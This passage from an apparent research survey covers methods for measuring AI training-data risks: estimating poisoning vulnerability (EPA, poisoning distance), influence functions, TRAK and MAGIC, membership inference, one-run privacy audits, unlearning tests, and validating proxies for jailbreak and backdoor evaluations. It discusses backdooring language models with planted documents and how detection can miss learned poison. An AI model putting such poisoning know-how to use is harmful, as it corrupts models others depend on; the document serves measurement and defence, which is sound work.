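EPA predicts attack success better when less of the training data is poisoned. With 1% poisoned, attacks on dog pictures almost always worked, regardless of EPA. With 0.1% poisoned, they worked 26% of the time on high-EPA pictures and 66% of the time on low-EPA ones.

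### Distance and budget

EPA gives a picture the same score whichever wrong label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues therefore also defined a poisoning distance δ, which depends on the label. Start with a clean model's parameters w, and compute the gradient g of the loss for giving picture x the attacker's label y_p. The gradient is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so moving against it makes the wrong label more likely. The distance is the size of the smallest single step that changes the prediction:

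δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = y_p}

A search that repeatedly halves the possible range finds δ quickly. For all nine wrong labels and one model, it took 1.3 seconds.

The step also produces a set of altered parameters, w_p, which misclassify the picture. The budget lower bound τ is an estimate of how much poison it would take for training to end there. If g_c is the gradient of the average loss on the clean data at w_p, then

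τ = max{(w_p · g_c) / K, 0}

where K depends only on the number of classes. Training settles at w_p only if the poison cancels the pull of the clean data, so a stronger pull requires a larger share of poison.

For planes, the average τ was 0.24% for the hardest label to induce and 0.19% for the easiest. The average distances were 0.119 and 0.105, and the attack success rates were 57% and 74%. Both metrics put the hardest and easiest labels in the right order for eight of the ten classes, but the values for individual pictures varied much more than these averages did.

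A defender can't treat τ as a guarantee, because it applies to one particular set of altered parameters, and an attacker might reach a different set that misclassifies the same picture with less poison. An attack that meets the bound could also fail, since meeting it is necessary but not sufficient.

### The price of avoiding poison

On CIFAR-10, EPA needed 100 clean training runs to score all 10,000 test pictures, whereas attacking one picture with one label took eight runs. EPA therefore saves a lot of training when comparing hundreds of targets, but a dozen direct tests would need about as much training as EPA. For a 13-billion-parameter language model, 100 clean runs would cost $3.9 million to $5 million at the rental prices used earlier, about eight times as much as all 72 models in Souly and colleagues' study.

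The finished model's confidence takes less compute to measure than EPA, which uses predictions from throughout training, but it did not work as a substitute. Xu and colleagues found a group of pictures with slightly lower EPA that the finished model classified with at least 98% confidence. The attack succeeded on them 91% of the time, compared with 47% for high-EPA pictures with similar confidence. The poisoning distance needs only finished models, so it is the most practical of the four metrics for large models, but its published tests used CIFAR-10.

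EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA ones, although high-EPA images were expected to be harder to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since the dataset has only 500 training images per class. They also used eight runs for this dataset instead of 100, which would have made the scores noisier.

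The study left out backdoors because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger, so none of its four metrics can be used to check the claim about 250 documents. The metrics measure vulnerability to one type of attack, in which the attacker changes images very slightly and keeps their correct labels.

### The influence of one training item

Influence estimates are more general, and in principle they apply to any training item and any measurement of the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics to estimate how a model's loss on a test item t would change if it gave a training item z more weight:

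I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained model's parameters and L for the loss. The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training item. It gives the direction and strength of the item's pull on the parameters. An item that the model already fits well has little pull.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the curve is steep, the other data hold the parameters in place. Where it is flat, a single item can move them a long way.
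- ∇L(t, θ) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the test item.
- The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient.

In a training set of n items, each item has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. Removing z reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I(z, t) / n.

The arithmetic is easy to check for a model with a single parameter, θ. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and training minimises the average of ½(z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. For the item 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so extra weight on this item raises θ at a rate of 6. The predicted change in θ from removing it is −6/5, or −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5.

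The error grows when we remove several items at once. The item 4 equals the mean, so its gradient is zero, and removing it alone changes nothing. Removing both 4 and 10 leaves a mean of 2, a change of −2, but the two estimates add up to only −1.2. Each removal gives the remaining numbers more weight in the mean. The estimates don't account for this because they always divide by the original five items.

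If an attacker plants 250 documents among a billion, this error is negligible, but adding up influence scores can fail for another reason. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents when 250 would have been enough. Removing any one of them leaves the backdoor intact, so each has an influence score close to zero. Their sum could also be close to zero, even though removing all 500 documents would remove the backdoor.

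Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a simple linear classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential images. For a small neural network, they tested the 100 most influential images but continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch. This is a weaker test because a model that starts at the old solution may stay near it.

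The same method can estimate the effect of an attack before anyone carries it out. Koh and Liang model the replacement of a clean item with a poisoned one by moving weight from the clean item to the poisoned one, so the estimate is the difference between their influences divided by n. This requires only the clean model. But the estimate is a linear extrapolation from a model trained without the trigger, and the effect of a backdoor that fails with 100 poisoned documents but works with 250 is not linear.

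Influence estimates can also miss poison that a model has already learned. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, point out that once a model fits the poisoned items well, their loss and gradients are small, so standard estimates rank them as unimportant. They correct for this by dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. To test the correction, they added 150 handwritten digits to a training set of 10,000 photographs and other images, then checked whether the estimates could trace predictions about digits back to those 150. The standard methods consistently failed, and the correction improved one measure of accuracy by up to 25 times. The correction helps investigators find poison in a model that has already trained on it, but it does not predict whether an attack will work.

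### TRAK and the test of an estimate

The Hessian of a 13-billion-parameter model would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, far too many to store. The influence function also assumes that training has reached the single best set of parameters, which is not true of neural networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, get around both problems by replacing the network with a simpler model:

1. For each training item, compute how the network's output would respond to a small change in each parameter. Treat these numbers as the item's features in a linear classifier.
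2. Multiply the features by a random matrix to get a much shorter list.
3. Apply a standard formula for linear classifiers to estimate the effect of removing each item.
4. Repeat this with several trained networks and average the results.

According to *DsDm* (2024), a random projection works because it roughly preserves what the formula needs, the products between lists of features, and averaging smooths out differences between training runs. But TRAK becomes less accurate when the lists are too short. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), it picked out the correct top-scoring training item 68% of the time with 1,350 features per item, but 26% with 450.

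Park and colleagues also proposed a way to test such estimates, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test item.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the items in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over the test items.

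An LDS of 1 means the predictions put all the retrained models in the right order, and guessing would score 0. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK scored about as well as an earlier method that learns the influences directly by training models on random subsets, and it was 100 to 1,000 times faster. But computing the LDS requires retraining 100 to 500 models, so a team without the compute to retrain can't check its estimates this way.

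The LDS can be high even when the predicted changes are the wrong size. In the example with five numbers, the estimates for removing any two of them are all 40% too small, but they are in the right order, so the LDS is a perfect 1.

Random subsets are also a poor test of whether an estimate can predict a backdoor. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned and each subset leaves out a random 1%, it leaves out only two or three poisoned documents on average. A method could get an excellent LDS on such subsets and still be wrong about what would happen if all 250 were removed.

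### Following the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates how each training item's weight affected the finished model's output by working backwards through every training step. This gives the exact influence of an infinitely small change in weight, without using a simplified model or assuming that training reached the best possible parameters. Removing an item entirely is a larger change, so the predicted effect of removal is still an approximation.

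When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods including TRAK. On a fine-tuning task with Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were less accurate when they removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%.

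Part of this advantage arises because Ilyas and Engstrom kept the seed and data order fixed and used MAGIC to predict how one specific model would have turned out. TRAK averages over several models to predict the outcome of a typical new run. Claims about poisoning are usually about typical runs, since an attacker does not know the developer's seed. Averaging MAGIC's results over many seeds would give such a prediction, but it would take many times the compute.

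For each test item, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. At the earlier prices, that would be roughly $120,000 to $250,000 for a 13-billion-parameter model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to study many test items. One backward pass can measure any weighted combination of items, so they choose a few combinations from which they can estimate the rest. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. Researchers studying poisoning may not need these savings, because they could define the average loss on all their trigger prompts as a single measurement and make one pass.

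Applying MAGIC to pretraining is much harder. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In the smaller model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps, this growth multiplies the quantity by at least 10⁵², more than the usual 32-bit number format can hold, and 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, and neither was clearly better than chance.

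MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues started from saved copies of the larger model and followed only the next 100 steps, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. For the smaller model, the LDS was only −0.08 over 400 steps, although those runs also used smaller batches. An attacker's documents would be scattered over hundreds of thousands of steps, so a short stretch would include only a few of them.

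Even accurate scores did not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09. So if MAGIC identified the most harmful of 250 planted documents in one run, that would do little to help predict which ones would be most harmful in the next.

Patterns for whole categories of text were more stable. In run after run, worked examples of arithmetic were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the training data overall. Their average score was close to zero because the helpful and harmful effects nearly cancelled out, so adding up the scores would suggest that the category hardly mattered. Lee and colleagues then removed all worked examples from the remaining training data of a model that was just beginning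 to learn the skill. After this training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random.

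## Can privacy leakage be measured without training many models?

Influence estimates measure how much a training item changed a model. For privacy, it often matters more whether someone with access to the finished model can tell members (items in the training set) from non-members, a task called membership inference. The most reliable method requires training many extra models, and the first substitutes that needed less computation had a flaw that made their results almost meaningless.

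### Comparing a model with its near-copies

A model usually predicts a text better after training on it, so the simplest attack measures the model's loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training set if the loss is low. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A proverb has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set, and a random string of digits may have a high loss even if it was. A common correction, described in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), is to subtract the loss of a second model, called a reference model. This removes much of the difference in difficulty between texts, but one reference model isn't enough to measure how much the loss varies between training runs.

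The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) measures that variation:

1. Take a large pool of data, draw many random halves of it, and train a reference model on each half with the same architecture and settings as the target model.
2. For an item x, collect the losses of the models that trained on x and, separately, of those that did not.
3. Work out how probable the target model's loss ℓ would be in each group, and take the ratio.

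Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in training) / p(ℓ | x not in training)

Suppose the losses on an item average 2.0 for models trained with it and 2.2 for models trained without it, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.05 from the target model is about 2.7 times as likely if the item was in its training data than if it wasn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that it was is 2.7 / 3.7, or 73%.

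Each item in the pool appears in about half of the random samples, so one set of reference models is enough to test millions of items. But every reference model requires a full training run. At the rental prices used earlier, training 128 reference models with 13 billion parameters each would cost $5 million to $6.4 million.

### How well does the strong attack work?

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this kind of repeated training at a smaller scale. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a public web dataset. They measured attack success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack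 gives 1.

Adding reference models helped less and less. For a target with 140 million parameters, going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. The team therefore used 128 in its other attacks. These are the results for models trained once through their data, with 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters in target model | AUC |
|---|---|
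| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing at every size but never reached 0.7, and its success did not rise or fall steadily with size. Some of that variation may be chance, because the table appears to rest on one target per size. When Hayes and colleagues trained all sizes on the same 8.3 million examples, larger models leaked more. A small model is therefore a poor proxy for a large one unless the researcher knows how the amount of data will grow with the model. When the team repeated the fixed-data experiment with 16 seeds, larger models also varied more between seeds.

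Other training choices mattered as much as size. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. In a ten-pass run, the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. The same architecture had an AUC of about 0.68 when trained for only one pass, well above the 0.573 after the first pass of the longer run. The researchers attribute this difference to different learning rates.

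AUC also doesn't show how unstable the attack's verdicts on individual items are. For many members, the chance that the attack identified them correctly was close to 50%, and it varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The attack could therefore flag a document in one run but not in another. Documents that were longer or appeared late in training tended to be easier to identify.

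Membership inference is a poor proxy for text extraction, at least for small models that see each document once. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 items with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the member easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

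Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what cheaper attacks could achieve under the same conditions. This is a reasonable working assumption, but a better attack could exceed that limit.

### Old text against new text

Before this study, several attacks that needed little compute had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large language models, higher than LiRA later reached with 128 reference models. The researchers testing these attacks could not retrain a large model with chosen documents left out, so they used documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, did this with Wikipedia articles.

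The two groups differ in more than membership. Later articles mention later events, people and dates, so anyone can sort many of them without using the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" attacks that looked only at the text. These separated the groups reliably and outperformed published attacks that had access to the model. The published attacks' high scores were therefore not evidence of leakage. On Pythia's training and test sets, which its developers had split at random, most attacks were only slightly better than guessing.

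Differences in topic or source can cause the same problem as differences in date. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a comparison between emails from the company Enron, which were in Pythia's training data, and emails from a separate spam collection. A classifier that never used Pythia told them apart with an AUC of 0.98. Official test sets can have this problem too. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the test set that was supposed to match the training set could be distinguished from it with an AUC of up to 0.85.

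Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. The cameras in iWildCam take bursts of almost identical pictures. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a model that has memorised the first will also do well on the second, and the attack will seem to fail.

Running a blind classifier first takes little compute and should be routine. If the classifier does much better than chance, the benchmark can't be used to show leakage without a correction. A blind score of 0.5 is evidence against only the differences that this classifier could detect.

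### Letting chance decide what goes in

The sound remedy is to choose the members at random. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with existing models. If the developers shuffled the training data, the documents used just before and just after any point in training come from the same distribution. A copy of the model saved at that point was trained on the first group but not the second. The method needs saved copies and a public record of the data, but no new training. The team applied it to Pythia and OLMo models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

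The choice of documents still affects the measured leakage. Hayes and colleagues found that recently seen items are easier to identify, so using members seen just before the copy was saved would make the model appear to leak more than using members from all of training. If some later documents have near-copies earlier in the data, the leakage will look smaller.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead inserted their own test items into the training data. They wrote or collected book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller sets used fewer levels). They removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the inserted items to keep the copy counts accurate. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without the insertions. The project,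 including some smaller experiments, took 200,000 A100 chip-hours, or about four months on the team's 64 chips.

The table shows the AUC of the simple loss attack on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are items randomly assigned to appear zero times.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
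| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A more elaborate attack, MinK%++, raised the scores for single copies only to between 0.545 and 0.58. The loss attack's AUC was 0.629 for all inserted book passages combined, but this figure is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how many passages the experimenters chose to repeat 64 or 256 times.

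Of these models, those trained on 100 billion tokens memorised more than those trained on 500 billion, even though the inserted items were the same. Memorisation therefore depended on an item's share of the data as well as the number of copies, unlike the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A privacy test on a smaller dataset would overstate the leakage, while a test on a smaller model would understate it, since the 8-billion-parameter models memorised items after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones did. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

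The timing of insertion also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted the items only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not measurably memorised them. When they inserted all the items in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if the items had been spread over the whole run. An experimenter who adds test items near the end to save compute will therefore measure close to worst-case memorisation.

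Different kinds of test item in one model might also affect one another. To check, the team trained three more models, each with only one kind of insertion (copyright, privacy or test questions), and got matching results. This supports the average results for each kind, but doesn't show that every pair of items is independent.

### Auditing privacy in one training run

Random insertion can also produce a guarantee of a sort, expressed in terms of differential privacy. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outcomes,

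P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ = 0, which is called pure differential privacy, an ε of 0 means that no one's data makes any difference. An ε of 1 means that including a person can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. If a coin flip decides whether an item goes in, an observer of the outcome can guess the result correctly with a probability of at most

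e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98.2% for an ε of 4.

Developers can achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a method that limits each item's effect on every training update and adds random noise. A mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound from experiment. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports an audit that caught a faulty implementation.

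The traditional audit trains hundreds or thousands of models with and without one item. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many items:

1. Choose m test items, usually called canaries, and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Score each canary, for example by how far training reduced its loss.
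4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

The canaries share a model, so their outcomes are not independent, as with the earlier case of several attack targets in one model. Steinke and colleagues proved that the audit is still valid. Under pure differential privacy, the chance of getting at least v out of r guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

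Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. The simple estimate of ε is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, but some of the correct guesses may be luck. To allow for this, the auditor finds the accuracy p at which 80 or more correct guesses would happen only 5% of the time:

P[Binomial(100, p) ≥ 80] = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.723

Setting p equal to e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln(0.723 / 0.277) ≈ 0.96

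So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 0.96. With 800 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound rises to 1.25. The number of guesses also limits how high the bound can go. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. For models with proven upper bounds on privacy leakage of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. Auditing lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% for the model with the weakest privacy protection. However, the researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the true confidence somewhat lower than 95%.

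These bounds also come from an unusually powerful auditor, who could see the model after every update and insert artificial updates instead of real images. The bounds were weaker when the auditor could add only images and see only the finished model. They weakened further as the share of ordinary training data grew, which is discouraging for web-scale models, where almost all the data are ordinary.

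### Why a low bound does not prove privacy

A low bound may simply mean that the auditor used a poor attack or made too few guesses. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, show that a perfect attack with unlimited guesses can fail too. They give three procedures with no privacy protection at all (ε is infinite) that an audit in one run would pass or nearly pass:

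- One procedure publishes a single randomly chosen record. That person has lost all privacy, but the auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and has to guess.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%, because a single run will almost certainly miss the disaster.
- The last publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of secret bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other bits can work out the missing one, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing about any single bit.

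Differential privacy protects every person, in every outcome, against an attacker who may know everyone else's data. A single-run audit measures something closer to how much the more exposed canaries leak, in a typical outcome, to an auditor who doesn't know which other canaries are in the data. A language model that reproduces one patient's record and nothing else could therefore get a reassuring result, especially if that record was not among the canaries.

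### Better bounds, and models that are already trained

Much of the later work tries to reduce the interference between canaries in the last of these examples. DP-SGD adds together the canaries' effects on a model's parameters. Auditors had avoided overlap by giving each canary its own parameter, but Keinan and colleagues found that the benefit of more canaries could outweigh the harm from some overlap. For a procedure with an ε of 2, using eight canaries per parameter raised the average bound from 0.49 to 0.62. They also proved that the auditor can validly learn the truth about each canary after guessing it and use that to improve later guesses. In a simplified test, this gave higher bounds, and adding canaries no longer lowered them. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) optimises the canaries themselves to be easy to detect without interfering with one another.

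Other papers changed the statistics. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor trains on one random item from each of many small sets, then guesses which item was used from each set. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), Xiang, Wang and colleagues replace the single number ε with a curve showing the trade-off between false alarms and missed members. They report lower bounds that match the theory for several private procedures, including ones with a δ above zero, where earlier one-run audits always fell short. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses a proof that the distribution of canary scores under DP-SGD approaches a bell curve, which lets the auditor use more information than the number of correct guesses.

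Readers need to check whether an audit reports an upper or a lower confidence limit. One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software toolkit, reports the upper end of a confidence interval as its "empirical epsilon", while Steinke and colleagues report a lower limit. For 80 correct guesses out of 100, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval corresponds to an ε of about 1.9, twice the lower limit calculated above.

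All these audits require someone to insert canaries during training, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. Cebere and colleagues try to avoid the need for canaries by correcting the comparison between known members and non-members. They train a classifier, without using the audited model, to estimate from content alone how likely each item is to be a member. They then discount correct guesses that were easy to make from the content.

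The test used GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Another model generated the passages used as non-members. Blind classifiers could tell real passages from generated ones with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, so the two sets differed moderately. The results are given as μ, an alternative to ε. If a procedure has a given μ, telling whether an item was included is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number was drawn from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart.

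| Passes through the data | Lower bound on μ, uncorrected | Lower bound on μ, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

At 150 passes, the uncorrected figure would imply that an attacker could identify members with 82% accuracy, but the corrected figure supports only 63% to 65%. The corrected figure still rises with further training, which suggests that the audit detects real memorisation. For the Enron comparison, the corrected bound was zero because the two sets of emails had too little in common for the method to separate leakage from differences in content.

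If the classifier misses some difference between the groups, the correction won't remove it and the audit will count it as leakage. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the classifier and the audit data, so that sceptics can try to build a better one. This may be the best check available to an outsider, but it is weaker than assigning the groups by coin flip, which rules out such differences by design.

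### Has a model really forgotten?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set, for example after a person asks a company to delete their records. The natural way to evaluate it is to compare the changed model with one retrained from scratch without those data. But developers use unlearning to avoid the expense of retraining, so most have no such model to compare with.

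Hubble provides a clean baseline because Wei and colleagues also trained matching models without the inserted items. They took the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and tried to remove half of the book passages and biographies that appeared 256 times in its training data. A successful method would make the model perform like the clean one on this half and leave its performance on everything else unchanged. None of the three methods they tested achieved this. All of them reduced the model's memorization of the chosen items, but also damaged its performance on the other half and on similar items that were not in its training data.

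Without the clean model, a developer might run a membership inference attack on the deleted items and conclude that the deletion worked if the AUC is close to 0.5. Das and colleagues warn against relying on existing attacks for this. In Hubble, the loss attack had an AUC of only about 0.54 on biographies that the model had seen once, so a developer asked to delete one of them could do nothing and still come close to passing. The attack's failure after deletion is therefore meaningful only if the same attack succeeded on the original model.

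An AUC far below 0.5 also fails the test, because the model predicts the deleted text unusually badly and an attacker who knows this can reverse the guess. The model's loss on that text should match the loss of models trained without it, allowing for normal variation between seeds.

Test results also depend on how the question is asked. Wei and colleagues inserted chats between users with assigned personalities. When they gave an 8-billion-parameter model a username and ten possible personalities, it barely beat chance. When they gave it the personality and ten possible usernames, it chose correctly up to 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times. This model had not undergone unlearning, but a developer who tested only the first question would have concluded there was nothing to delete. Similarly, for Wikipedia passages that a model had seen four times, the loss showed memorisation but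 a test of word-for-word recall did not. A test of unlearning should therefore include several ways of asking for the same information, and compare each answer with the clean model's.

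## How can a proxy be shown to be valid?

A proxy can support one conclusion and be useless for another, so researchers need to decide what they want to conclude before they check whether the proxy is valid. They may want to show that an attack can work, how often it works, that it does not work at all, or that one attack or defence is stronger than another.

### Which conclusion?

Showing that an attack can work requires the least evidence. One verified success is enough if a clean model does not behave the same way, but it proves the claim only for the model that was attacked.

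To compare two attacks or two systems, researchers also need a proxy that makes the same kinds of mistakes about both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two chatbots that comply with half of all harmful requests. A program that judges the outputs is right 80% of the time for each chatbot. Even so, it gives one an attack success rate of 46% and the other 60%. If α is the true success rate, the expected result is

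measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The example works if T = 0.76 and F = 0.16 for the first chatbot, and T = 0.90 and F = 0.30 for the second. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both, but it is stricter with the first.

A proxy that agrees closely with the real measurement can still show differences that do not exist. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated experiments in which a language model rates texts in place of people. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a model that rates consistently adds little random noise, so even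 a small bias becomes statistically significant.

A proxy that ranks attacks correctly may not show how often each one succeeds. The backdoor z-score, for instance, does not correspond to any particular success rate. To estimate the size of an effect, researchers have to know how proxy values relate to real outcomes, and this relationship can change with the model or dataset.

The hardest conclusion to support is that an attack has no effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much can be concluded from a test that finds no harmful output. If 520 independent prompts produce none, the true rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would pass this test 59% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. When each trial is a training run, researchers have far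 fewer trials than this.

More trials do not help if the test can't detect the effect. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, which in backdoor research would be a model known to contain a backdoor. Suppose a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If a new model is equally likely to be backdoored or clean, a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 50% to 10%. If the test instead flags 85% of clean models, a negative result lowers the probability only to 40%. Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how well their tests do on them.

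Even with a sensitive test, a proxy can support only claims about the attack tested, such as "this attack works in fewer than 5% of runs", because a better attack may exist.

### Comparing a proxy with full runs

To validate a proxy, a team must first define the outcome the proxy is meant to predict, including the model, the rule for success and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it allowed its own method 392 outputs per request and the rival only one. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent one chatbot unmodified harmful requests 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A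 proxy could predict the success rate for a single attempt well and the rate for many attempts badly, or the reverse.

The team should then compare the proxy with full runs that played no part in designing it. Wang and colleagues' work on choosing training data shows how to do part of this. They argued for training proxy models at a very low learning rate and tested the two assumptions behind that argument. They found that a model's results at a low learning rate predicted its results after tuning, and that low-rate rankings of datasets stayed similar as models grew. They then compared small proxies with tuned larger models on 23 versions of the training data. However, those versions appear to have helped inspire the method, so a new set would be a stronger test.

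Correlation alone is not enough to judge a proxy. In this invented example, a team uses a small model to predict the success rates of six attacks on a large one:

| Attack | Predicted success rate | Success rate in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 22% |
| C | 20% | 38% |
| D | 30% | 62% |
| E | 40% | 90% |
| F | 45% | 78% |

The correlation is 0.98, and the proxy puts 14 of the 15 possible pairs of attacks in the right order. It reverses only the two strongest attacks, E and F, so a defender who used it to find the worst case would prepare for F and miss E, which works more often. The predictions are also too low by an average of 25 percentage points. Doubling them would reduce the average error to less than 5 points but leave E and F in the wrong order.

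Besides the correlation, a validation report should therefore include the rank agreement, the average error and how well the proxy picks out the strongest attacks. It should also show how uncertain these figures are. With only six attacks, a standard 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.78 to nearly 1. The full runs have errors too. If the success rates of E and F each came from ten runs, their standard errors would be about 9 and 13 points, so the team couldn't be confident that E was really stronger.

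The choice of attacks or targets also affects the result. A proxy can look very good if the team tests it only on extreme cases. For example, ergodic prediction accuracy separated the easiest and hardest targets in CIFAR-10 but predicted little in a random sample. The team should validate the proxy on the range of cases where it plans to use it.

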